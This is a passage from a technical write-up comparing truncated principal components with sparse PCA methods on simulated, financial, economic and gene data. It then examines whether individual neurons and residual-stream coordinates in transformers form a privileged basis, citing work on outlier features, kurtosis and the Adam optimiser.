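Truncation uses v_S itself. It leaves out Σ_S, which contains the variances of the kept units and the correlations between them.

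The units' variances matter even when only one unit is kept. That unit's squared correlation with the component's score is λvⱼ²/σⱼ², where σⱼ is the unit's standard deviation, so a low-variance unit with a small weight can correlate with the score as strongly as a high-variance unit with a large weight. Suppose two units have standard deviations of 10 and 1 and correlate at 0.99. PC1 gives them weights of 0.995 and 0.099, but the second unit alone correlates at 0.99 with PC1's score.

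Correlations matter because the kept units may duplicate each other. Suppose three units have variance 1, units 1 and 2 correlate at 0.9, and each correlates at 0.5 with unit 3. The PC1 weights are then 0.62, 0.62 and 0.48. Truncating to two units keeps units 1 and 2, which are near-duplicates, and the truncated score correlates at 0.962 with the full score. Keeping units 1 and 3 instead raises the correlation to 0.974 with their original weights and 0.984 after refitting. The difference is small here because PC1 is partly protected, as explained earlier. The later components in the food data lack this protection, and their losses are much larger.

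Some statisticians suggest ranking units by their correlation with the component instead of by weight. This corrects for unequal variances but not for units that duplicate each other. Jolliffe reports that neither ranking reliably gives the best subset.

These cases are consistent with the factor-model theorems. With one factor and independent noise of equal variance, v_S is an eigenvector of Σ_S, so refitting changes only the scale, and the m units with the largest weights are the best m to keep. Real activations will depart from these assumptions to some degree. The effect is easy to check, since refitting m units only requires solving m linear equations. A large gain from refitting is a sign that the original weights combine the kept units poorly.

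### Searching for few units directly

Sparse PCA starts from the limit on the number of units instead of imposing it at the end:

maximise wᵀΣw over directions w of length one with at most m nonzero weights

For a given set of m units, the solution is simply PC1 of those units alone. Choosing the set is difficult. There are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 units from 4,096.

Chowdhury, Drineas and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation Algorithms for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, note that sparse PCA is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Any graph defines a covariance matrix in which each point is a unit, two units have covariance 1 if a line joins them and 0 otherwise, and every unit has the same variance c, chosen large enough to make the matrix valid. The variance captured by a component with m units can reach c + m − 1 only if every pair of those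 units is joined. An algorithm that always solved sparse PCA exactly could therefore find fully connected groups in any graph, which is itself an NP-hard problem. Even getting arbitrarily close to the best variance is NP-hard, according to earlier work that Chowdhury and colleagues cite. These are worst-case results, and particular datasets may be much easier.

Sparse PCA also differs from truncation in its goal, which is to find high variance rather than to preserve a particular component. In the three-unit example, the near-duplicates are the pair with the most variance, because their correlation increases their combined variance, but a different pair best predicts PC1.

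The two goals can select entirely different units. Suppose ten units all correlate at 0.2 with one another, two further units correlate at 0.9, and the two groups are uncorrelated. All units have variance 1. PC1 weights the ten units equally and has variance 2.8. Truncating it to two units keeps two of the ten, and the resulting score has variance 1.2 and a correlation of 0.68 with PC1. Sparse PCA limited to two units selects the other pair, whose score has variance 1.9 but no correlation with PC1, so it doesn't show what PC1 responds to.

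### Three ways of choosing units jointly

Since an exact search is impractical, most methods replace the limit on the number of units with something easier to handle. SCoTLASS, which Jolliffe and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, maximises variance under an extra constraint on the sum of the absolute weights:

|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| ≤ t

If a direction of length one has m nonzero weights of equal size, their absolute values sum to √m, so a small t forces the weight onto few units. At t = √d the constraint has no effect and the result is ordinary PCA. At t = 1 only one unit has a nonzero weight.

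Jolliffe applies SCoTLASS to a standard dataset of 13 measurements on timber pit props. The first sparse component has nonzero weights on exactly the seven measurements that truncating PC1 would keep. It captures 29.1% of the variance, compared with 32.5% for PC1. The methods diverge at the fourth component, where SCoTLASS gives zero weight to the measurement with the fourth-largest weight in PC4 and a weight of 0.16 to one whose weight in PC4 is only 0.02. Part of the difference arises because each SCoTLASS component must be orthogonal to the earlier sparse components instead of the ordinary ones.

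Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2004), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, criticise SCoTLASS as slow, short of guidance on how to choose t, and not sparse enough when it has to retain a lot of variance. They turn PCA into a regression problem instead. For one component, their method minimises

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − αβᵀxᵢ‖² + λ₂‖β‖² + λ₁‖β‖₁, with ‖α‖ = 1

where xᵢ is the activation vector on input i. The vector β turns the units into a score, and α turns the score back into an approximation of the units. Without the last term, the best β is proportional to PC1. The last term penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets some of them to exactly zero.

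The algorithm starts from the ordinary component and alternates between two steps. The first step fixes α and finds β by penalised regression, which accounts for correlations between units. If two units carry the same information, the regression can reduce the weight on one because the other is already in the model. The second step fixes β and solves for α directly.

The regression step requires a lot of computation when there are many units. Zou and colleagues recommend the general algorithm for up to about 100 variables and derive a simpler one for data with thousands, such as gene measurements. The simpler algorithm corresponds to a very large λ₂, which reduces the regression to soft-thresholding. This subtracts a fixed amount from the absolute value of each weight and sets the weight to zero if the result would be negative. On the first pass, the algorithm applies soft-thresholding to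 the weights of PC1 one unit at a time, so it chooses units jointly only by repeating the two steps.

Shen and Huang's method of 2008 is even closer to truncation. It approximates the data matrix X by a product uwᵀ, with one score in u for each input and one entry in w for each unit, and penalises nonzero entries of w. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute Xᵀu, which measures how strongly each unit varies with the current scores.
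2. Shrink the small entries or set them to zero, which gives w.
3. Compute new scores Xw and rescale them to length one, which gives a new u.

If u starts as the scores of PC1 and step 2 keeps the m largest entries, the first pass of this sparse PCA algorithm is exactly truncation. The second pass measures how strongly every unit varies with the truncated scores and again keeps the m largest values, so a dropped unit can return if it varies strongly enough with the kept ones. Running a few more passes after truncation therefore shows whether the choice of units is stable.

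A stable choice of units isn't necessarily optimal. In the example with ten weakly correlated units and two strongly correlated ones, repeated passes stay on the first pair selected, even though the strongly correlated pair has higher variance. This is an advantage when interpreting PC1, because the strongly correlated pair is unrelated to it.

Truncated and sparse components also tend to correlate with one another, so adding up their variances counts some variance twice. Zou and colleagues correct for this by counting only the part of each component's variance that earlier components don't explain.

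### What theory guarantees for thresholding

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound for a thresholding method without assuming anything about the true weights. It differs from plain truncation in two ways, because it pools several components before choosing units and refits the weights afterwards:

1. Choose an accuracy ε and compute the first 1/ε principal components.
2. For each unit, add up its squared weights over these components.
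3. Keep the units whose total is at least ε/m.
4. Find the direction of greatest variance that uses only the kept units, counting only the variance that lies in the first 1/ε components.

The squared weights of each component add up to one, so the total over all units is 1/ε. At most m/ε² units can therefore pass the cut-off. If V* is the largest variance that any m units can achieve, the resulting direction z satisfies

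zᵀΣz ≥ ½V* − (3/2) ε Tr(Σ)

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the units.

The error term comes from ignoring the later components and the dropped units. None of the later components can have more variance than ε Tr(Σ). Each dropped unit has small weights in all the components used, so no direction with m nonzero weights can gain more than ε Tr(Σ) from the dropped units. The factor of ½ comes from an inequality that separates the contributions of kept and dropped units. Pooling components also lets this method find the strongly correlated pair in the example above, which has no weight in PC1 but makes up all of PC2.

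For neural networks, the bound is usually too weak to be useful. With 4,096 units and m = 10, the limit of m/ε² falls below 4,096 only if ε exceeds 0.049. The right-hand side is then positive only if some set of ten units can capture about 15% of the total variance along a single direction, which can happen if a few units have enormous variance. If all units have equal variance, no ε makes the right-hand side positive while keeping the limit below the total number of units. The method may still work well then, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The bound also covers only variance, not how closely z resembles PC1.

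Other results concern recovery of a true direction from limited data. Iain Johnstone and Arthur Lu (2009), in *On Consistency and Sparsity for Principal Components Analysis in High Dimensions*, assume one true direction plus independent noise of equal variance in every unit. Let γ be the number of units divided by the number of observations, and let ω be the signal's variance along the true direction divided by the noise variance of one unit. When both numbers are large, the estimated PC1 satisfies

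squared cosine with the true direction ≈ (ω² − γ)/(ω² + γω)

if ω² exceeds γ, and otherwise the estimate is nearly orthogonal to the truth. Take a factor that accounts for 0.1% of the variance in 4,096 units, so that ω is about 4.1. With 1,000 independent observations, the cosine is only 0.61. With a million, it is 0.999.

Johnstone and Lu show that selecting units first can solve this problem. Their method keeps the units with the largest sample variances, runs PCA on those alone and then sets small weights to zero. It recovers the true direction even when there are far more units than observations, provided the true weights are concentrated, meaning that the r-th largest weight shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/q) for some q below 2. Flat and Gaussian directions violate this condition as the layer grows. The method also relies on the noise being equal across units, since otherwise it may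 select units because they are noisy.

In *Automatic Sparse PCA for High-Dimensional Data*, Kazuyoshi Yata and Makoto Aoshima study thresholding of the component's own weights, which is closer to truncation as defined here. They find that it can work well when observations are scarce, but the result depends heavily on the cut-off. To address this, they first correct the component's estimated variance for noise, which makes its weight vector longer than one, and then keep the largest weights until their squares add up to one. The advantage over ordinary PCA again depends on most of the squared weight lying in relatively few units.

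In these two results, thresholding removes estimation error. PCA on a million tokens has little such error to remove, even after accounting for the dependence between neighbouring tokens. The results matter more for components estimated from a few hundred prompts. They also assume true sparsity, which the factor-model theorems don't require.

### When truncation beats a penalty

Pelger and Xiong compare truncation with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of absolute weights. Their Proposition 3 assumes a single factor and errors that are independent across units with equal variance. The penalised method regresses each unit on the PC1 scores with an L1 penalty on the slopes, then uses those slopes as weights. If both methods keep the same number of units, then in the limit of many units and observations, truncated scores correlate with the true factor at least as strongly as penalised scores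 do.

In this setting, both methods keep the same units, and only the weights differ. Truncation leaves the kept weights in proportion to the loadings ℓⱼ. The penalty subtracts the same amount from each, which changes the proportions. For any weights w on the kept units, the squared correlation with the factor rises with

(Σ wⱼℓⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ²

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this is largest when w is proportional to ℓ. Shrinking all the weights by the same percentage would do no harm, but subtracting a constant takes proportionally more from the smaller ones.

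To remove every dropped unit, the penalty must subtract about as much as the largest dropped weight. In the earlier example with 4,096 units, Gaussian loadings and a factor that accounts for 1% of the variance, keeping 41 units by truncation gives a correlation of 0.88. Soft-thresholding to the same 41 units gives about 0.83. Many of those units had loadings only slightly above the cut-off, so after the subtraction they do almost nothing to average out the noise.

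Pelger and Xiong call the setting of the proposition restrictive. If units have correlated errors, weights proportional to the loadings are no longer optimal, and a method that considers units jointly may choose a better set of units. The disadvantage also disappears if the penalty only selects the units and an ordinary regression then sets their weights.

### Reading weights as loadings

A deeper criticism of sparse PCA, introduced at the start, is that researchers often treat weights and loadings as the same thing. The terminology encourages this. Zou and colleagues say that their method produces "sparse loadings", although the sparse vector β contains the weights used to compute the score. Pelger and Xiong similarly complain that work on sparse PCA typically uses one shrunken vector both to compute the factors and to describe how units respond to them.

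As the earlier example of two nearly identical neurons showed, a unit with zero weight may respond to a truncated component as strongly as the kept ones. The sign of a weight can also mislead. In the refitted version of PC2 in the food data, vegetables have a weight of −0.27, even though families with high scores spend more on vegetables. The covariance between vegetables and the full PC2 is λ × 0.41, which is positive. Regression errors are uncorrelated with the units used in the regression, so vegetables have exactly the same covariance with the refitted score. The negative weight corrects for something that vegetables share with bread and milk.

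Very different weights can also produce the same scores. If two neurons always have identical activations, their combined weight can be put on either neuron or split between them without changing the scores. If their activations are only nearly identical, small changes in the data can determine which neuron truncation keeps, so two runs may produce different lists of neurons for practically the same component.

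The weights of a truncated component are therefore best read as coefficients for computing its score, while the recomputed loadings show which units rise and fall with that score.

### Varimax before truncation

Varimax, the rotation method introduced earlier, chooses the rotation that maximizes the sum of the fourth powers of all the directions' weights, provided the directions have length one and stay orthogonal. A direction with all its weight on one unit contributes 1 to this sum, while a direction with weights of equal size on eight units contributes 0.125.

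Jolliffe gives an example using painters' scores for composition, drawing, colour and expression. The two largest weights account for 71% of the energy in PC3 and 78% in PC4. After a varimax rotation of these two components, the shares rise to about 88% and 98%. The second rotated component is almost a pure contrast between expression and composition, so truncating it to those two variables loses very little.

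Jolliffe recommends rotating only components with similar variance. In the painters' data, PC3 and PC4 account for 10.0% and 7.3% of the variance before rotation, and 9.3% and 8.0% after. When two components have nearly equal variance, the data determine the plane they span much better than the individual directions within it, so choosing new directions in that plane loses little. Rotating a dominant component together with weak ones would spread its variance among them and hide its dominance.

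Rotation has other drawbacks. The result can depend strongly on how many components one includes. Rotated components also generally can't keep both orthogonal directions and uncorrelated scores. Software commonly scales each component by its standard deviation before rotating, and using the rotated vectors as weights then loses both properties. In Jolliffe's example with Mediterranean sea temperatures, one component rotated this way had correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 with the other two, and its direction was at angles of 61 and 76 degrees to theirs.

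Rotation also does not solve the problem that Cadima and Jolliffe identified, because the kept units may still duplicate each other or need different weights once the others are removed. Varimax also accounts for only one kind of simplicity. In data on ten intelligence tests taken by 150 children, PC1 has similar weights on all ten tests, so it is easy to read as an average score. Varimax breaks this component up, and truncating PC1 would keep a few tests only because their weights are slightly larger.

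## Tests on simulated, financial and economic data

In a simulation, researchers know the true factors and can compare truncated scores with them directly. Pelger and Xiong simulated 100 units that respond to a single factor with Gaussian loadings, and ran each setting 1,000 times. A run succeeded if the truncated scores had a correlation of at least 0.975 with the factor (a squared correlation of at least 0.95). The share of successful runs rose steeply as they kept more units, and almost every run succeeded with ten. Keeping only four was enough in almost every run when the simulation had more than 250 units in total.

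These factors were very strong, each accounting for about 63% or 71% of the total variance, depending on the setting. In the earlier example with 4,096 units and a factor that accounts for 1% of the variance, a correlation of 0.975 would take about 450 units, or 11% of the total. If the factor accounted for 9% of the variance, about 20 units, or 0.5%, would be enough. Pelger and Xiong report that 5–10% of the units are usually sufficient, but this percentage depends on the factor's strength and the number of units, so it does not carry over to other data.

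The simulations also support two of the theoretical results. With about five or more units kept, the lower bound on the probability of success was close to the share of simulated runs that succeeded, so the bound is a usable guide when its assumptions hold. Dividing each unit by its noise level before truncating improved the results, as the theory predicts for units with unequal noise. With two factors, keeping about five to ten units per factor was again enough in almost every run.

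### Truncation against sparse PCA

A harder simulation had five equally strong factors, 100 units and 100 observations. The noise was stronger in some units than in others, and it was correlated between neighbouring units. In their April 2019 manuscript, Pelger and Xiong compared three methods on such data, all with the same number of nonzero weights:

- truncation, with loadings recomputed by regression
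- sparse PCA, with the same sparse vector used as weights and as loadings
- sparse PCA, with loadings recomputed by regression

Truncation had the highest correlations with the true factors and the smallest error in reconstructing the data. It fitted the data about as well as full PCA. Sparse PCA's error was about twice as large with sparse loadings as with recomputed ones. Both versions have identical scores, so this difference comes entirely from using weights as loadings.

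In the July 2020 draft, Pelger and Xiong report that truncation can be almost twice as good as sparse PCA, but they leave out the version of sparse PCA with recomputed loadings. Much of the gap probably reflects the sparse loadings. In the earlier manuscript, they describe truncation as only slightly better than sparse PCA with recomputed loadings.

Two features of the comparison favour truncation. The true loadings were Gaussian, so there were no zeros for sparse PCA to find. On the test data, Pelger and Xiong re-estimated the loadings for truncation but kept the training loadings for ordinary sparse PCA. The version of sparse PCA with re-estimated loadings gives a fairer comparison because it shares this second advantage.

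### Stock portfolios

Pelger and Xiong then applied truncation to 370 portfolios of US stocks, using 638 months of returns between 1963 and 2016. Each portfolio holds stocks that are similar on one of 37 characteristics, such as company size or recent returns. Each characteristic has ten portfolios, from the lowest tenth of stocks to the highest.

The true factors are unknown here, so the test compares the truncated principal components with the full ones. The table gives the R² from regressing each full component's scores on the scores of all five truncated components.

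| Full component | 10 portfolios kept in each | 20 kept | 30 kept | 40 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| PC2 | 0.912 | 0.948 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| PC3 | 0.771 | 0.883 | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| PC4 | 0.918 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| PC5 | 0.837 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.923 |

These figures come from the July 2020 draft. The 2019 manuscript by Pelger and Xiong has 0.992 instead of 0.912 for PC2 with ten portfolios, which would mean that the fit became clearly worse with twenty. All the other entries are identical, so 0.992 is probably a misprint. The fit could decline slightly, because the truncated scores with twenty portfolios are not simply the scores with ten plus new information.

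With 30 portfolios per component, the average R² is 0.95. Each R² is computed from all five truncated scores, which together can include up to 150 portfolios, or 41% of the data. The table therefore shows that the five truncated components jointly contain nearly the same information as the five full ones, but not how well an individual component, such as PC5, matches its own truncated version.

PC1 is a market factor with positive weights throughout, and truncating it affects the direction much more than the scores. If its weights were equal, keeping 30 of the 370 would give a cosine of only 0.28 with the full direction. The R² for its scores is still 0.996, because most portfolios rise and fall with the market and a few of them are enough to measure it. The short list is less useful for interpretation, because it can suggest a market-wide movement but can't confirm one without the loadings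 of the other 340 portfolios.

Truncation aids interpretation most clearly for PC4. All 30 of its remaining weights belong to portfolios based on five momentum strategies, which buy stocks that have recently done well and sell those that have done badly. The weights have opposite signs for the lowest and highest portfolios, as expected from such strategies. Pelger and Xiong note that there are already signs of momentum in the full component, but it has nonzero weights on all 370 portfolios. Truncation shows that the momentum portfolios alone contain almost all of the information in the full component's scores.

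The remaining labels are less certain. Pelger and Xiong call PC2 a value factor, which concerns how cheap stocks are relative to measures such as earnings, and they link PC5 to profitability and asset turnover. They called PC3 a "price-value-size" factor in 2019 and a "big-price" factor in 2020, although the reported fit had not changed, so even a short list of variables can be interpreted in different ways.

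To compare truncation with sparse PCA, Pelger and Xiong estimated the weights on the first half of the months and tested them on the second half. The truncated components stayed very close to the full ones. Sparse PCA did substantially worse, and recomputing its loadings reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Replacing the penalty in sparse PCA with a strict limit on the number of nonzero weights gave similar results. However, part of this test measures how closely each method reproduces ordinary PCA, which is the purpose of truncation but not of sparse PCA.

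### Macroeconomic series

The second dataset consists of 128 monthly series on the US economy from 1959 to 2018, including employment, prices, interest rates and housing. Pelger and Xiong extracted eight components. When they kept ten series in each, R² was between 0.949 and 0.961 for the first five components, but only 0.799, 0.833 and 0.767 for the last three. With 25 series, the last three values rose to between 0.929 and 0.943. This agrees with the theoretical result that components with less variance need more units.

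The regression on all the truncated scores matters even more here than in the portfolio data, because eight components with ten series each can include up to 80 of the 128 series. With 25 each, the total is 200, so some series must appear more than once, and the regression may use nearly all of them. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen series would help show how much of the fit comes from choosing the largest weights.

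The labels also become less distinct. PC2 is a price factor, but PC3 and PC4 are both described as interest and exchange rate factors. PC6 combines the labour market with the stock market, and PC8 combines the labour market with interest and exchange rates. Each list is easy to read, but several don't point to a single economic cause.

Sparse PCA with recomputed loadings did better on these series than on the portfolios. In the 2019 manuscript, Pelger and Xiong report that it sometimes had a slightly smaller test error than both full PCA and truncation. Noise levels also vary more across these series than across the portfolios, and in the 2020 draft, PCA weighted by noise level had a smaller test error than ordinary PCA.

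### Matching a component or finding the true variables

Zou and colleagues constructed an example in which truncation selects the wrong variables. It has two independent hidden factors, V1 and V2, with variances of 290 and 300. A third factor, V3, equals −0.3V1 + 0.925V2 plus a little noise. Variables 1 to 4 measure V1, variables 5 to 8 measure V2, and variables 9 and 10 measure V3, each with added noise of variance 1.

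The aim is to recover V2 from variables 5 to 8 and V1 from variables 1 to 4. PC1 gives variables 5 to 8 a weight of −0.395 each, but variables 9 and 10, which measure V3, get −0.401 each because V3 is so similar to V2. Truncating PC1 to its four largest weights by magnitude therefore selects variables 9 and 10 and an arbitrary two of the four that measure V2. Sparse PCA correctly selects variables 5 to 8. For PC2, both truncation and sparse PCA correctly select variables 1 to 4.

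Zou and colleagues conclude that truncation can misidentify the important variables. But comparing the scores, using the covariance matrix of their example, gives a different result.

| Component | Share of variance | Correlation with PC1 | Correlation with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PC1 | 60.0% | 1 | 0.96 |
| Truncated to four variables | 38.8% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sparse PCA with four variables | 40.9% | 0.96 | 1.00 |

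Truncation matches PC1 better, while sparse PCA matches V2 better and explains slightly more variance. PC1 is a mixture of the hidden factors, so a method that closely reproduces it will not isolate V2. The truncated scores still have a 0.99 correlation with V2, so scores can be nearly right even when half of the selected variables are wrong.

The data on 180 pit props, introduced earlier, show how duplicated variables affect the variance explained. Zou and colleagues gave truncation and sparse PCA the same number of nonzero weights in each component: seven, four and four in the first three, and one in each of the next three. The table shows the cumulative variance, with overlap between components removed.

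| Components included | Truncation | Sparse PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 45.4% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 55.3% |
| 4 | 64.1% | 62.7% |
| 5 | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| 6 | 72.9% | 75.8% |

(Zou and colleagues print 68.3% and 71.9% for the last two truncation figures, but their values for the separate components add up to the totals above.)

Truncation explains more variance than sparse PCA with the first four components. In both methods, the fifth component is the number of knots and the sixth is their diameter. Truncation has already used both measurements in its second component, and the diameter again in its third, so its fifth and sixth components explain little additional variance. Sparse PCA gives the two measurements almost no weight until the fifth and sixth components. Sparse PCA's advantage therefore comes from less repetition across components rather than from better individual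 components.

Truncation and sparse PCA select almost the same measurements for the first component, but truncation includes the number of annual rings at the top of the prop, while sparse PCA instead includes the density of the oven-dried wood. Density has the second-smallest weight in PC1, and sparse PCA reverses its sign relative to the other measurements. As in the French food data, the best weight for a variable can be very different once other variables are left out.

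With six to eight nonzero weights in each component, truncation explained 80.8% of the variance. SCoTLASS, an early sparse PCA method, explained 78.2% with the same numbers of nonzero weights, and full PCA explained 86.9%.

Zou and colleagues also tested data with 16,063 genes and 144 samples, a size closer to that of a neural network layer. PC1 explained 46% of the variance, and sparse PCA explained 40% with 2.5% of the genes. When both methods used the same number of genes, truncation always explained slightly more variance than sparse PCA, and only about 2% of the selected genes differed. This similarity is unsurprising because Zou and colleagues used the simplified version of their algorithm for this dataset, which relies on soft-thresholding.

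This result also depends on how unevenly the variance is spread across genes. The variance along a direction of length one can't exceed the total variance of the units it uses, so the selected 2.5% of genes must account for at least 40% of the total variance. When a few units vary this much more than the rest, a sparse component can explain a lot of variance without capturing a pattern shared by many units.

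### Structure that sparse methods miss or invent

Guerra-Urzola and colleagues compared six sparse methods on simulated data with zeros in the loadings, in the weights or in both. They generated 10,800 datasets of each type, with 10 to 1,000 variables. Two of the methods rotated the components and then set small loadings to zero, which is similar but not identical to truncation.

Thresholding after rotation sometimes did well and sometimes did much worse than Shen and Huang's method, which repeats a truncation-like step until the result is stable. Shen and Huang's method was the best overall at finding which variables belonged to a component. GPower, a method that searches for sparse weights, was best at explaining variance. All the methods were given the true number of components and the true proportion of zeros, which a researcher with real data would not know.

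These two goals can conflict, as they did on data from 500 people who answered a personality questionnaire with 240 questions, 48 for each of five traits. Five ordinary principal components explained 24% of the variance. GPower's components explained 22% but included almost no questions about neuroticism. Shen and Huang's method explained only 18%, but its components matched the intended traits much better. Varimax followed by thresholding also largely recovered the questionnaire's design.

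The methods differed even more in explained variance on gene data with 43,893 measurements. GPower explained 31% of the variance with 97% of the weights set to zero, compared with 32% for full PCA. Shen and Huang's method explained almost none with 97% of the loadings set to zero. A component contributes nothing to the reconstruction of a gene whose loading is zero, which is a practical reason to recompute the loadings after truncation.

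Sparse loadings can also create patterns that are not in the data. In *All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful*, Camacho, Smilde and colleagues tested several sparse PCA algorithms on simulated data, including noise-free spectra. Some algorithms find one component, subtract its contribution from the data and search the remainder for the next. The subtraction can leave artefacts that later components pick up.

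Suppose two units always have the same value f, and the first component uses only unit 1, with the loading of unit 2 set to zero. Subtracting this component removes f from unit 1 but leaves it in unit 2. The remainder varies in unit 2 alone, which never happened in the original data, and this variation will appear in the next component as a new pattern. Subtracting with recomputed loadings would remove f from both units.

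Camacho and colleagues found that such artefacts from subtraction can make up a large part of a component when components share variables. The method of Zou and colleagues could instead leave a large share of the variance out of the model when its components were very sparse. Truncation avoids the artefacts because it computes all the full components before cutting any of them, but it can still leave out variance, as it does with the pit props data.

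### Variables that already have names

In all the real datasets above, people had named and defined the variables before the analysis. A list of portfolios sorted by recent returns immediately suggests momentum, which financial researchers already knew as a common pattern in stock returns. The questionnaire was even easier to interpret because its designers had assigned each question to a trait.

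The design of the portfolio data also made the component easier to name. Each characteristic appears in ten portfolios, and several characteristics are variants of momentum, so the largest weights could form a recognisable group. These near-duplicates add less information to the scores than independent variables would.

The neurons in a network have only index numbers, so after truncating a component to ten neurons, a researcher still has to find out what each one responds to.

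## Measurements of whether single coordinates matter in transformers

A coordinate of the residual stream may not be a natural variable to keep or drop, unlike a stock portfolio or a price index. The result of truncation depends on the coordinate system, and a transformer's architecture places almost no constraint on which coordinate system the residual stream uses.

### Rotating the residual stream

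Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I, and replace every residual-stream vector h by Rh. To compensate, multiply each matrix that writes to the residual stream by R on the left and each matrix W that reads from it by Rᵀ on the right. A read then gives

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

which is what it gave before. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so normalisation steps that divide by the length also work as before. The network computes the same function with entirely different coordinates.

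PCA gives equivalent results in both versions. The covariance matrix Σ becomes RΣRᵀ, each component v becomes Rv with the same variance, and the scores are identical because (Rv)ᵀ(Rh) = vᵀh. But the component weights can change completely. For example, a rotation can turn (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which reduces the largest coordinate's share of the energy from 100% to 25%. The reverse rotation concentrates a flat direction in one coordinate.

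A random rotation makes the weights of any fixed direction nearly Gaussian, so the top 1% of coordinates hold about 8% of the energy, as calculated earlier. If truncating a component to its top 1% of coordinates preserves much more energy than that in a real model, something in training must have aligned the component with the coordinates.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation argument by applying a random rotation to all of a trained model's matrices. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 nats, and the rotation changed it by much less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

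Normalisation layers are a partial exception. LayerNorm subtracts the average over all coordinates, which singles out one direction, and most normalisation layers multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale. Moving these scales into the next weight matrix doesn't change the function the network computes, but it does change the activations after normalisation, so PCA on those activations depends on an arbitrary choice of where to put the scales.

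### Why MLP neurons are different

The same argument fails inside an MLP, because the function σ acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so the computation depends on the neurons' axes. Experiments that keep only the strongest neurons, covered later, can therefore treat individual neurons as parts of the network.

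The architecture fixes the axes but not always the scale along each one. With ReLU, one can double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights without changing what the MLP computes. The neuron's activations are then twice as large, so PCA gives it more weight. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before PCA removes this ambiguity.

### Outlier coordinates in trained models

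Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test set of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. If training treated all residual-stream directions alike, large features would spread over many coordinates.

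They also used a measure that needs no cut-off. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. For the coordinates x₁, …, x_d of one activation vector, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = average of (xⱼ − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (xⱼ − μ)²]²

If each feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of a sum of features are nearly Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis of the activations, averaged over many tokens, was far above 3, but a random rotation brought it to almost exactly 3.

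High kurtosis is evidence of a privileged basis, whether that basis comes from the architecture or from training. But a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features themselves could have Gaussian activations.

High kurtosis also doesn't guarantee that components will truncate well. Suppose one coordinate equals 100 on every token and the others vary between −1 and 1. Every activation vector then has very high kurtosis, but PCA subtracts each coordinate's mean, so the outlier coordinate becomes 0 on every token. An outlier coordinate gets weight in the components only if its value varies between tokens.

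To find the cause of the heavy tails, Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, but the tails remained. They also tested whether numerical rounding was responsible by training two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at each read and write. Both performed as well as the original and had a residual-stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

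In the model with one shared rotation, heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for computation. With independent rotations, the tails were very small. The outliers therefore seem to arise because all the layers use the same coordinates. By elimination, the researchers suspected that the cause was Adam, the optimiser that updates the network's parameters during training, but they did not consider this proved.

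### How the optimiser creates special coordinates

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the parameters in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the gradient rotates the step. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. On its first step, it moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. If that amount is 1, a gradient of (1, 0) gives a step of (1, 0), ignoring signs. Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees makes it (0.71, 0.71), and the step becomes (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long.

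In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared optimisers on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which applies a random rotation to the gradients, uses Adam to calculate a step from them and rotates that step back. The models in the table have the same architecture, including two changes described below. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

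| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also rescales each parameter | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps, and the one with momentum predicted text better than the Adam model, so poor training does not explain its low kurtosis. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and a modified attention mechanism together reduced kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 on tokens after the first, with no loss of performance. *S2D* (2026) cites a separate comparison in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed much lower with SGD.

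Kurtosis also depends on the normalisation layers and the softmax, not only on the optimiser. The OrthoAdam model in the table has one learned scale for all coordinates in each normalisation layer. With a separate scale for each coordinate, its kurtosis was 381. The model also uses a modified softmax. The ordinary softmax makes each attention head's weights add up to one, but the modified version lets a head attend to almost nothing. With the ordinary softmax, the model's kurtosis was 323. Kaul and colleagues describe outlier activations and excessive attention to the first token as separate phenomena, but the softmax result suggests that they interact.

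Other studies of normalisation also suggest that outliers have several causes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found outliers with every normalisation layer it tested, and kurtosis was highest with one that had no learned scales. But *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the learned scales in LLaMA-13B create many additional outlier coordinates after normalisation. Replacing the scales at those coordinates with their average or with zero noticeably reduced the number of outliers.

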